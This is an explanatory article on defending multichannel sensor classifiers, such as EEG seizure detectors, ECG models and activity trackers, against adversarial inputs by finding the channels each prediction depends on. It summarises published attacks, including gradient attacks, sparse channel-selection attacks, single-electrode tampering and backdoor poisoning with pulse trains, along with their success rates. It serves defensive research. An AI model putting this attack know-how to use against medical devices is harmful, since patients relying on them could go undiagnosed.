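# Finding the input channels a sensor model relies on, as a defence against adversarial inputs

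## What is a critical channel, and how could finding it protect a model?

Many machine-learning models take in several sensor signals at once. A seizure detector reads voltages from electrodes spread over the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), a heart monitor reads the leads of an electrocardiogram, and a fitness tracker reads the three axes of an accelerometer. Each of these signals is an input channel. As with image classifiers, someone who can make small, carefully chosen changes to the input can make these models give a wrong answer.

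One kind of defence works after the model is deployed. For each input, the defender identifies the few channels the prediction depends on and uses that information to raise an alarm or discount those channels. The practice has no settled name. Few papers study it directly on sensor data, and some of the evidence comes from image models and may not carry over to sensor models.

### A window of signal, and how to attack it

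Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, audited four seizure detectors. One of them, a small neural network called EEGNet, takes 18 channels in windows of four seconds, at 128 samples per second. A window is then an array $x$ with $C = 18$ rows and $T = 512$ columns, or 9,216 numbers, where $x(c,t)$ is the value on channel $c$ at time $t$. The network turns the array into a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, here "seizure" and "background", and the prediction $\hat{y}$ is the class with the highest score. The margin is the winner's lead over its best rival:

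$$m(x) = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} f_k(x).$$

If the scores are probabilities and seizure scores 0.05, the network predicts background with a margin of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

An adversarial input $\tilde{x}$ is close to the original input $x$, but the model mislabels it. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, wrote this as two conditions for brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for devices such as wheelchairs. The change must satisfy $|\tilde{x}(c,t) - x(c,t)| \leq \epsilon$ for every channel $c$ and time step $t$, and the model's output for $\tilde{x}$ must differ from the true class $y$. Their attacker inserts a "jamming module" between the preprocessing and the classifier, for instance on the link that carries the signal from the headset to a phone.

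Finding such an input turns out to be cheap. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly on $x$. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images, takes one step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

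The gradient gives the direction in which a small nudge to each of the 9,216 numbers raises the loss, and the method nudges every number by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the damage with a linear model. If the model has $n$ weights of average size $\bar{w}$, the nudges shift its output by $\epsilon \bar{w} n$. No number moves by more than $\epsilon$, but the shift grows with $n$, which is large for a window of EEG.

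Projected gradient descent repeats the step in smaller pieces. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step overshoots. These two remain the stock attacks on EEG models; Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, still build their robustness evaluation around them.

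How much a change to the input lowers accuracy depends far more on its direction than on its size. Zhang and Wu trained EEGNet to distinguish four imagined movements using signals from 22 electrodes. It got 67% right on clean data and 66% after they added random noise of size $\epsilon$. A one-step gradient attack of the same size cut its accuracy to 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. That attack was white-box, which means the attacker knows the model's parameters. Zhang and Wu also ran a black-box version, in which the attacker can only feed inputs to the system and record its answers. The attacker trains a substitute model on those answers and attacks the substitute. In one such test, accuracy fell from 56% to 24%.

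Mohammadi and Zarei limited the attack to changing each value by at most 5% of its channel's standard deviation. A single step raised the predicted seizure probability of a background window from 0.05 to 0.89, and the altered traces almost exactly overlap the originals. When the attack was used to hide seizures in a large hospital collection, the share that EEGNet detected fell from 58% to 2%. The weakness also appears outside EEG and neural networks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020) attacked a neural network and an older nearest-neighbour classifier on 18 public datasets of multichannel recordings, and both were susceptible on all 18.

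In their standard form, the two gradient attacks alter every channel. The defence is aimed mainly at an attacker who can alter only one channel, such as a loose electrode or a spoofed gauge.

### When a channel is critical

Write $x_{-c}$ for the window with channel $c$ masked, that is, with its values replaced by zeros, by typical values, or by a reconstruction from the other channels. Keep the original prediction $\hat{y}$ and ask what is left of its lead:

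$$m_c(x) = f_{\hat{y}}(x_{-c}) - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} f_k(x_{-c}).$$

Channel $c$ is critical for the input $x$ if $m_c(x) \leq \tau$, for some small tolerance $\tau \geq 0$. When $\tau = 0$, a channel is critical if losing it changes the prediction or leaves a tie. A positive $\tau$ also includes channels where losing the channel nearly changes the prediction.

The verdict depends on what goes in the channel's place. A row of zeros looks like a detached electrode, which is realistic enough, but if the model never met one in training, its margin may collapse because the input is strange and not because the channel mattered. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, replace a channel with the same channel from another recording. The substitute then has a natural shape and has merely lost its connection to everything else in the window.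 (Attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its contribution, can give a cheaper estimate of the same dependence.)

Masking one channel at a time can also miss much of a model's reliance on its inputs. In a forecasting model for electricity use with 321 channels, Choi and colleagues found that replacing all the channels other than the target raised the error by 53%, while replacing a single one raised it by 0.03% on average. The model depended heavily on the other channels as a group but barely on any one of them. To detect this kind of reliance, a defender has to mask channels in groups, and the number of masks grows quickly. For 18 channels, there are 18 single masks, 153 pairs and 816 triples.

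Most of the literature on important channels measures their average importance over a dataset, rather than their importance for a single input. Zheng and Lu, in *Investigating Critical Frequency Bands and Channels for EEG-based Emotion Recognition*, use the term "critical channels" for electrodes they identified by examining the weights of networks trained to recognise three emotions in 15 people. Kim and Hahn (2024), in *CAFO*, rank sensors over a whole task or for each class. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) states explicitly that its relative channel importance, computed from the model's final weights, describes broad patterns and not a single instance.

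A channel's average importance across a dataset can differ from its importance in a single window. A seizure that begins under the left temple may show up on only a few electrodes, which are then critical for that window whatever their rank over a thousand patients. An average ranking also can't be used to distinguish clean windows from attacked ones, because it stays the same for both. And a ranking may not carry over from one model to another. When Choi and colleagues compared three neural forecasters on identical data, the models' channel rankings were almost uncorrelated (the median rank correlations lay between −0.09 and 0.10).

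### The idea behind the defence, and what it assumes

Suppose a toy classifier adds up evidence from four channels, where positive values favour class A and negative values favour class B. The correct answer is always A. Masking a channel removes its term from the sum. The numbers are invented.

| Window | Ch. 1 | Ch. 2 | Ch. 3 | Ch. 4 | Sum | Sum without ch. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +2.5 (A) | +1.6 (A) |
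| Attack on channel 1 | −2.0 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 (B) | +1.6 (A) |
| Attack on all four | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 (B) | −0.3 (B) |
| Clean, but one-sided | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +1.1 (A) | −0.4 (B) |

No channel is critical in the clean window. The attack on channel 1 has to outweigh the three unaltered channels, which makes channel 1 the only critical channel. This exposes the attack, and masking channel 1 restores the correct answer.

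The defence therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that an attack on few channels makes the prediction depend on them more than clean predictions depend on any channel. The second is that the remaining channels still carry enough evidence for the right answer. The lower half of the table shows each assumption failing. When an attack is spread over all four channels, none of them is critical, so the defence can't detect it. The last window is clean, but channel 1 is critical, and masking it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

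Real networks don't add up evidence this simply, so both assumptions need to be tested. Clean recordings provide some evidence on the second. Mohammadi and Zarei silenced two electrodes at a time and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were right. SeizureTransformer, the largest of their detectors, lost only 0.02 to 0.03 from a score of 0.62. EEGNet lost 0.13 from 0.57 on the same recordings when they silenced the two electrodes at the back of the head, and 0.29 from 0.51 on recordings from another hospital. This may be partly because EEGNet reads differences between pairs of electrodes, so a silenced or hijacked electrode corrupts every channel that uses it. The second assumption can hold for one model and fail for another on the same patients, so a defender would have to check it for the system at hand.

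*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) cites an earlier channel selection method that discards 70% of the data on average without hurting accuracy, so such recordings must contain a good deal of redundancy. But that method picks the channels before training, and the classifier learns to use only those. A defender who masks channels at deployment has a model that learned to use all of them, which makes such results less encouraging for this defence than they look.

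### Detection, repair and adversarial training

A defender can use critical channels for detection or repair. Detection raises an alarm when a prediction depends on a few channels much more than is normal for clean inputs. This requires only the first assumption. Repair masks or down-weights the suspect channels and predicts again, which requires both assumptions and a correct guess about which channels to suspect. A false alarm takes up someone's attention, whereas a bad repair replaces a correct answer with a wrong one without alerting anyone.

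Both uses depend on the method that picks out the channels, and an attacker can target that method too. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers* (2026) describes an attack that flips the prediction while making the explanation point to a region the attacker chose. Throughout this field, it is hard to defend against an attacker who knows the defence and plans around it.

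The more common approach changes the model beforehand. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for parameters that do well against the worst allowed change to each training example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

In adversarial training, the trainer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate on attacked images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, lists adversarial training among the most common defences and mentions several versions for EEG, including one that pairs it with a detector.

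The gains look smaller on sensor-like data. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, tested this defence on a large archive of single-channel series. Accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks rose from 44% to 54%, but accuracy on clean data fell from 82.3% to 80.7% and training took 22 times as long.

A defence that acts at inference time doesn't change the model's parameters, so a hospital could in principle add one to a detector it bought and cannot retrain. However, it requires extra runs of the model on every window. A defender can also combine it with a defence that changes the parameters.

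### Three other things called channels

Searches on this subject also turn up work on hidden channels, which are the feature maps that each layer of an image network produces. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, found that adversarial images over-activate hidden channels that count against the correct class. In their method, a small auxiliary network makes a provisional prediction. The method then uses gradients to score each channel's relevance to the top few classes, and multiplies the channels by weights that push the harmful ones towards zero. Added to adversarial training, it raised accuracy under a strong attack by 4 percentage points on a standard image benchmark. An earlier method, channel-wise activation suppressing, also rescales hidden channels by their importance.

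This is only loosely similar to discounting a suspect electrode. A hidden channel is a mixture that the network computes from its input. No attacker controls one hidden channel while the others stay clean, so the argument that clean channels will outweigh the corrupted one doesn't apply. Yan and colleagues also train the network with the reweighting in place, which a defender of an already trained sensor model can't do.

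In Wi-Fi sensing, which recognises people's movements from the way they disturb radio signals, "the channel" is the path between transmitter and receiver. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes the measurement of this path, called channel state information, as an array of complex numbers, one for each pair of antennas and each narrow frequency band. Each number records how much the path weakens the signal and shifts its phase. A model that reads these values over time has many input channels in the sense used here, all describing one radio channel. These input channels are also physically related, and attack success rates dropped sharply when Gopalakrishnan and Hailes required attacks to respect such relationships.

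*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) defines side channels, a term from computer security, as unintended leaks through the physical effects of computing, such as power draw, radio emissions or timing, from which an outsider can recover secrets. A covert channel is a leak that a compromised device produces on purpose. Both carry information out of a device, while an adversarial input goes into it.

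## How many channels must an attacker change?

The point where an adversarial input enters the system limits how many channels the attacker can alter. An attacker who tampers with one electrode has much less control over the input than one who can rewrite the whole recording.

### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker can gain access through a single device or cable. MHealth, a public dataset of people doing 12 physical activities, has 23 channels from three units worn on the chest, left ankle and right wrist. An attacker who compromised the ankle unit could alter its nine channels but not the other 14. *Analyzing Deep Learning for Time-Series Data Through Adversarial Lens* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2020) also describes an attacker who jams a wireless sensor and transmits false readings in its place.

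Other attackers interfere physically with one sensor, without tampering with the electronics. For example, the preprint *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that sound can corrupt an accelerometer's readings by making the chip inside it resonate.

An attacker at the sensor has little time to compute a change, because the sensor sends on each reading as it takes it. The fast gradient sign method needs the full window of readings before it can compute a change to that window. Belkhouja and Doppa avoid this problem with a universal pattern, which the attacker computes in advance to fool the model on most inputs.

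The strongest attacker controls the data stream and therefore every channel. Zhang and Wu's jamming module, which sits between the preprocessing and the classifier, works this way. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Meng, Huang and colleagues, including Wu, doubt that such a module is practical. In a real system the preprocessing and the classifier may form one unit, and the attacker has to know when each trial starts to line up the changes with the signal. A system that stores its recordings before analysing them is more exposed, because an attacker who gets into the storage can read a whole window before altering it.

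The defence suits attackers who hold one device or one sensor, because the channels they can't reach still carry evidence for the right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model gives a rough idea of what it costs to outweigh that evidence. An attacker who controls $k$ of the $C$ channels reaches only a share $k/C$ of the inputs, so the shift in the output falls from $\epsilon \bar{w} n$ to

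$$\epsilon \bar{w} n \cdot \frac{k}{C}.$$

An attacker who changes only $k$ of $C$ channels has to make each change $C/k$ times as large to do the same damage as one who changes them all. If the attacker changes one channel of an 18-channel seizure detector, that change must be 18 times as large. A change of that size is easier to notice, and it makes the prediction depend on one channel, which is what the defender looks for.

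An attacker on the stream has neither problem. They can spread small changes over all 18 channels, leaving the defender no critical channel to find and no clean channel to use instead. The defence could still work if the attacker chose to alter only a few channels, but they don't have to.

The factor of $C/k$ assumes that the model's weights are spread evenly over the channels. If they aren't, the factor can be much smaller for an attacker who changes the channels with the largest weights.

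### Picking the right channels

Feng, Wang and Ding, in *SAGA*, tested how few values an attack on EEG needs to alter. They write the altered window as

$$\tilde{x}(c,t) = x(c,t) + \theta_c \, M_t \, \delta(c,t),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the whole window, $\theta$ is a mask with one entry per channel, and $M$ is a mask with one entry per time step. The entries lie between 0 and 1, so a value changes only if its channel and its time step both have nonzero entries. The attacker sets a limit on the number of nonzero entries in each mask.

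The attack is white-box and repeats three steps. First, it moves the mask $\theta$ along the gradient of the loss and keeps only the largest entries, up to the limit. Second, it does the same for the mask $M$. Third, it improves $\delta$ with both masks held fixed. For comparison, Feng and colleagues ran an iterated gradient attack that changed randomly chosen channels and time steps. Both attacks altered 5% of the channels (about three on a 64-electrode cap) at 5% of the time steps, or one value in 400, and the largest single change was the same size for both.

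| Task | Network | Clean accuracy | Random places | Chosen places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face perception | EEGNet | 94.1% | 70.6% | 0% |
| Face perception | DeepConv | 85.3% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 99.4% | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| Imagined movement | DeepConv | 66.7% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Sights and sounds | EEGNet | 91.7% | 54.2% | 16.7% |
| Sights and sounds | DeepConv | 72.2% | 63.9% | 8.3% |

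Many of these accuracies are fractions with small denominators (94.1% is 16/17 and 11.1% is 1/9), so the test sets may have been small. But the accuracy gap between attacking random places and chosen ones is at least 37 percentage points in every row, and most of the damage came from knowing where to attack. In the example Feng and colleagues plot, the chosen electrodes cover one small area of the scalp.

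They also measured how large the changes had to be. Going from 2% to 10% of both the channels and the time steps multiplies the number of altered values by 25. It also reduced the smallest change that brought EEGNet's accuracy on the face data down to zero from 42% of the largest value in the recording to 1.1%, a factor of 38. The linear model predicts a factor of 25, which isn't far off. A simple check on signal size might catch the spike needed at 2%, but the change needed at 10% may not be visible.

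Belkhouja and Doppa's attacks, which they call MTS-AdLens, don't require the model's parameters. The attacker eavesdrops on the sensors, has the target model label the recordings, and trains a substitute on the result. The next step is to rank the channels by how much the substitute depends on them:

1. Set one channel to zero in every validation window and record the drop in the substitute's accuracy. Do this for each channel in turn.
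2. Put the channel with the largest drop at the top of the list, and keep it at zero from then on.
3. Repeat with the remaining channels until the list is complete.

The attacker then alters as many of the top-ranked channels as they can reach. A defender could use the same procedure to find which channels to watch, but it gives only an average ranking over many windows.

Belkhouja and Doppa tested these attacks on convolutional networks with four datasets, including recordings of daily activities with 107 channels of body-worn sensors and another set with 36 channels. With 30% of the channels altered (about 32 of the 107, or 11 of the 36), one-step attacks produced error rates of up to 20% on windows the model had previously classified correctly. On smart-home data, projected gradient descent cut accuracy by 80% with under 40% of the channels altered. For the 107-channel data, they also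 mention an accuracy loss of about half with 20% of the channels altered, but don't name the attack. These attacks needed many more channels than Feng and colleagues' did, probably in part because the attacker had to work from a substitute.

Here too, altering a few of the top-ranked channels did more harm than altering a larger number of random ones. The ranking also differed between networks with different architectures, so an attacker who ranks channels using a substitute network may alter the wrong ones.

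### A single gauge

*One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) lets the attacker change only one channel. In its scenario, a hacker adds a small offset to one instrument, such as a thermometer. The main test uses the Tennessee–Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant also used in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024). Each sample is a snapshot of 52 variables, and the classifier must identify which of 21 faults, if any, has occurred.

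The attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It changes one variable at a time, in random order, to find one that alters the predicted fault. Zhuo and colleagues fooled a deep network on 36.5% of the samples it had classified correctly when they allowed a shift of 10% of the variable's value, and on 62.6% when they allowed 20%. The attack also fooled two older kinds of classifier, though somewhat less often.

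They then compared this with projected gradient descent on all the variables, holding the Euclidean length of the change equal, and the two attacks succeeded about equally often. This would be surprising if the network's weights were spread evenly. In the linear model, a change of fixed length moves the output $\sqrt{52} \approx 7$ times as far when the attacker spreads it over all 52 variables as when it goes into an average one. So the network is probably much more sensitive to a few variables than to the rest. Zhuo and colleagues' measurements support this. The loss had far steeper gradients along variables 17 and 48 than along most others, and those two were the easiest to attack.

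These success rates assume that the attacker can pick any of the 52 variables for each sample. An intruder with access to one gauge can change only that gauge's reading, and some variables, such as 3 and 26, were hard to exploit.

The network also classified only 75.8% of clean samples correctly, and the faults that were easiest to attack were those it already classified poorly. Clean samples of these faults are close to a decision boundary, so they may well have a critical channel too, which would make them hard to tell from attacked ones.

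### A single sensor on the body

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework*, the 2025 preprint that mentions the sound attack, confines each attack in its own experiments to one sensor in the MHealth data. The 23 channels fall into eight groups, one for each sensor, such as the three axes of the ankle accelerometer or the two leads of the chest ECG. The attacker knows the network's parameters and has to make it predict a particular wrong activity, which is harder than causing just any error.

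Even so, the attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time on average. The ankle accelerometer was the most vulnerable sensor at 99.8%, and the wrist magnetometer the least at 91.0%. In each case the other seven sensors were unaltered, but the altered sensor outweighed their evidence about what the person was doing.

The preprint, though, scales every channel from 0 to 1 and lets the attacker change each value by up to 0.6, so these success rates may not hold for a subtle attack. It also gives the network's clean accuracy as 94.3% in one place and 98.2% in another.

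The changes transferred poorly between sensors. A change computed for one sensor worked on another of the same type 28–42% of the time. It worked about 3% of the time on a sensor of a different type, such as when moved from the ECG to the motion sensors. The preprint cites this as a reason to add redundant sensors and check them against each other. But an attacker who has compromised the ankle accelerometer will compute a change for that sensor, and doesn't need it to work on the wrist. Poor transfer mainly hinders an attacker who wants to reuse one pattern on several sensors at once.

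### A pulse on a few electrodes

Meng and colleagues avoid the timing problem by corrupting the training data. Their attacker adds recordings that contain a faint, regular train of pulses to the training set, all labelled with the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The network learns to associate the pulses with that class, which creates a backdoor. The model works normally until someone adds the pulses to a new recording, and then it predicts the attacker's class. At that point, the attacker doesn't need gradients or the start time of the trial.

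Meng and colleagues put the pulses on every channel in most of the experiments, but they also tried random subsets of channels. The attack's success rates against DeepCNN, one of the networks they attacked, were as follows.

| Task | Channels | Pulses on all | On 30% | On 20% | On 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error in a speller | 56 | 94.3% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 85.5% |
| Imagined movement | 15 | 75.4% | 92.7% | 90.9% | 91.9% |
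| Response to a target image | 32 | 98.7% | 90.8% | 72.6% | 57.3% |

Ten per cent of the electrodes is five or six in the speller task, three in the image task, and one or two in the imagined-movement task. On the imagined-movement data, pulses of the kind Meng and colleagues used fooled a DeepCNN trained on clean data only 4–6% of the time, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect.

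This attacker needs access to the training data as well as to a few electrodes. That is a demanding requirement, but Meng and colleagues point out that the attacker could publish a poisoned dataset and wait for people to use it. Masking should expose a prediction that depends on pulses in two or three channels, but not one that depends on pulses in every channel, which an attacker can produce through a single electrode.

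### One electrode can feed many channels

Channels are often calculated from shared electrodes, so the number of altered channels can greatly overstate how many things the attacker had to touch. The standard 12-lead ECG is a clear case. It uses electrodes on the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL), six on the chest, and a neutral one on the right leg. Each lead is a difference between voltages. For the chest leads, the machine subtracts an average of the three limb electrodes, which LITFL's *ECG Limb Lead Reversal* calls Wilson's central terminus. Suppose that someone adds a disturbance $d$ to the left-arm electrode:

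| Lead | How the machine calculates it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| I | LA − RA | $+d$ |
| II | LL − RA | none |
| III | LL − LA | $-d$ |
| aVR | RA − (LA + LL)/2 | $-d/2$ |
| aVL | LA − (RA + LL)/2 | $+d$ |
| aVF | LL − (RA + LA)/2 | $-d/2$ |
| V1 to V6 | chest electrode − (RA + LA + LL)/3 | $-d/3$ each |

An artifact from one arm electrode changes 11 of the 12 ECG leads. Meyers describes a man with chest pain whose ECG showed a dramatic artifact from the left-arm electrode. Lead II was the only normal limb lead, and the chest leads were also distorted. ACLS Medical Training's *Guide to Understanding ECG Artifact* describes a similar case with the right-arm electrode, in which lead III looked normal.

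If an attacker tampers with a single electrode, a defender who masks one lead at a time would see the attack spread over nearly the whole input. A guarantee that covers up to three altered channels would not cover this attack. Masking by electrode or by device makes more sense, but it requires knowing which electrodes or device each channel comes from.

The defender can also use this shared structure. The 11 changes have fixed proportions, so arithmetic can remove some of them. Adding (I + II)/3 to a chest lead cancels the left arm's contribution and leaves the chest electrode measured against the right arm. Together with lead II, the six corrected chest leads give seven clean signals, though these aren't the 12 leads the model was trained on.

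EEG has the same weakness, because an amplifier measures each electrode against a reference. Channel $c$ records $e_c - e_{\text{ref}}$, so a disturbance $d$ at the reference appears as $-d$ in every channel. Meng and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows which electrode is the reference can put the pulses into every channel by adding them at that electrode alone.

Some systems subtract the average of all channels instead. This removes pulses that are identical on every channel, which is why Meng and colleagues tried subsets of channels. If the pulses are on $k$ of $C$ channels, the affected channels keep $d(1 - k/C)$ and the others each gain $-dk/C$. With one electrode out of 20, its own channel keeps 95% of the pulse and each of the other 19 gets 5%, inverted. The attack is still concentrated in one channel, but it now affects all 20.

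### Attacking a model without access to it

Most of these attackers need the model's parameters or at least its outputs. *SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) shows that attackers of some EEG systems need neither. Developers increasingly build such systems on a public encoder, a large network already trained on many recordings to turn a window of EEG into a list of numbers. They add a classifier for their own task and keep the finished model private, but an attacker can still download the encoder.

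The attacker also needs a few labelled recordings for the same task, 20 per class in the main experiments. They run these through the encoder and rescale the representations so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot don't dominate the comparison. They then average the results within each class to get a typical representation of it. They score a new window for each class by how closely its representation matches the typical one. These scores stand in for the private classifier, and a single gradient step against them produces the adversarial input. The step changes no value by more than a tenth of its channel's standard deviation.

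Cong and colleagues tried this attack on imagined movement, emotion recognition and seizure detection. With three general-purpose encoders, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) fell by 31.8 points when the private model used the public encoder unchanged, and by 14.0 points when the developers had retrained the encoder for their task. Among the seizure detectors with retrained encoders, the loss ranged from 3 to 22 points. When the labelled recordings came from one person in a different dataset, with different equipment, accuracy on imagined movement still fell by 16.7 points on average.

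This attack changes every channel, so the attacker must control the data stream. Belkhouja and Doppa's results suggest that an attack can succeed with both limited knowledge and limited access, since their attacker had only a substitute model and a fraction of the channels, but that attacker could query the target. Someone with one electrode and a public encoder would have to find the right channels without querying the deployed model.

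## How are the channels behind a prediction found?

A defender who hopes to spot an altered channel needs a score for every channel in every window. Several methods compute one, and most of them start from the margin. To follow it as the window changes, keep the original prediction $\hat{y}$ fixed and write its lead on any window $z$ as

$$g(z) = f_{\hat{y}}(z) - \max_{k \neq \hat{y}} f_k(z).$$

So $g(x)$ is the margin $m(x)$, and $g(x_{-c})$ is $m_c(x)$, what is left of it without channel $c$.

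### Deleting one channel at a time

The simplest method masks channel $c$, runs the model again and measures how much of the lead disappears:

$$D_c = g(x) - g(x_{-c}).$$

The method runs the model $C + 1$ times for $C$ channels (65 times for a cap with 64 electrodes), and a computer can process these runs as one batch. The defender needs only the model's scores, so the method works on a detector whose parameters the manufacturer keeps secret.

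Researchers who study explanations call this feature ablation, and they usually delete single values or short stretches of signal. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, tested it on synthetic recordings in which the informative values were known. Each recording had eight channels of 500 time steps, and only a stretch of 100 steps in two randomly chosen channels carried information about the class. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every informative value ranks above every uninformative one. Random scores had an average precision of 0.05.

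On a network called ConvTran, deleting one value at a time took 12 minutes and reached 0.37. Cutting each channel into 5 to 20 pieces and deleting one piece at a time took 14 seconds and reached 0.46. A defender who only wants to know which channel matters can treat each whole channel as one piece, though Serramazza and colleagues didn't test pieces that large.

### Gradients

A gradient costs even less. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivative of $g$ with respect to every value in the window, however many channels there are. Adding up the absolute values gives a score for each channel:

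$$G_c = \sum_t \left| \frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x(c,t)} \right|.$$

A channel's gradient measures how much the lead would move if the channel changed slightly, not how much of the present lead comes from that channel. For example, the output of the toy classifier that adds up evidence from four channels moves one-for-one with each channel's evidence, so all four gradients are the same size in both the clean window and the window where the attacker has pushed channel 1 to −2.0. The gradient also shrinks towards zero when a model is so confident that its output has levelled off.

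Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with both problems. The defender picks a baseline window $b$, such as all zeros, moves from $b$ to $x$ in a straight line, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$I(c,t) = \big(x(c,t) - b(c,t)\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x(c,t)}\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

These values add up to $g(x) - g(b)$, so each one is a share of the lead gained between the baseline and the input. Summing them over time gives each channel's share, $I_c = \sum_t I(c,t)$. In the toy classifier's attacked window, where class B leads by 0.4, channel 1 gets +2.0 and the other three channels get −1.6 in total.

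In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over perhaps 50 points on the line, which takes about 50 forward and backward passes regardless of the number of channels. On Serramazza and colleagues' synthetic data, integrated gradients took 15.5 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for deleting single values, but its average precision was lower, at 0.27. Both gradient methods need access to the model's parameters.

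The way a defender sums a channel's scores over time also matters. If a channel pushes towards "seizure" for one second and equally hard against it in the next, a signed sum gives it zero. Summing absolute values avoids this cancellation, but the shares then no longer add up to the lead, and a noisy channel can score highly without any net effect. Serramazza and colleagues rank channels by averaging the scores over time and then over the whole dataset. A defender needs scores for a single window, so has to skip the second average.

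### Shapley values and redundant channels

Suppose two channels carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so both score zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on the pair.

Shapley values avoid this by testing each channel alongside every possible set of the others. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all channels, and let $v(S)$ be the lead $g$ when the defender masks every channel outside the set $S$. The Shapley value of channel $c$ is

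$$\phi_c = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{c\}} \frac{|S|!\,(C - |S| - 1)!}{C!} \Big( v(S \cup \{c\}) - v(S) \Big).$$

The formula is equivalent to masking every channel and then restoring them one at a time. The Shapley value of $c$ is the rise in the lead when $c$ is restored, averaged over all possible orders. With two identical channels, the first one restored brings back the whole lead and the second adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each gets one half.

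However, each channel also gets one half when the model needs both of them. In this table the full lead is 1, and it is 0 when the model lacks what it needs:

| Case | Loss from deleting channel 1 | Loss from deleting channel 2 | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either channel is enough | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Losing one channel does no harm in the upper row, but losing either one removes the lead in the lower row. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so a defender who wants to know whether a single channel is critical still has to delete it and check the result. Shapley values are better for finding channels that a model relies on jointly, although each score shrinks as more channels share the credit. Ten identical channels would get a tenth each.

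Computing Shapley values exactly requires $2^C$ sets of channels, which is 262,144 for an 18-channel detector and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 channels, so programs sample instead. Sampling 100 random orders of 64 channels takes about 6,400 runs per window. Serramazza and colleagues computed sampled Shapley values for ConvTran in 6.3 hours when scoring single values and 7.3 minutes when scoring longer pieces. The scores for pieces were as accurate as deletion on ConvTran and more accurate on another network (0.54 against 0.40). KernelSHAP, an approximation that needs less computation, did no better than random scores on single values.

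Masking channels in groups can also reveal redundancy, but 64 channels form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. At a thousand model runs per second, testing the triples alone would take 42 seconds, about ten times the length of the four-second window being explained. If four channels carry the same signal, masking three at a time will still not reveal the redundancy.

A defender who knows the sensor layout can group the 64 electrodes into eight scalp regions and mask whole regions, which leaves only eight single deletions, 28 pairs and 56 triples to test. Redundant electrodes are often neighbours, so they would tend to fall in the same region.

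### Sets of channels that settle the prediction

Deletion tries one replacement for a channel. A stricter approach looks for a set of channels that settles the prediction whatever the others do, within some limit. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, define such sets for individual input features, and treating all the values of a channel as one block extends the definition to channels. Keep the channels in $S$ as received and take the rest from another window $\tilde{x}$. The set $S$ is sufficient if

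$$g(x_S, \tilde{x}_{\bar{S}}) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \|\tilde{x} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

All the channels together are always sufficient, so the goal is to find a sufficient set that is small, in one of two senses. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any of its channels would make it insufficient, and cardinally minimal, or smallest, if no other sufficient set has fewer channels.

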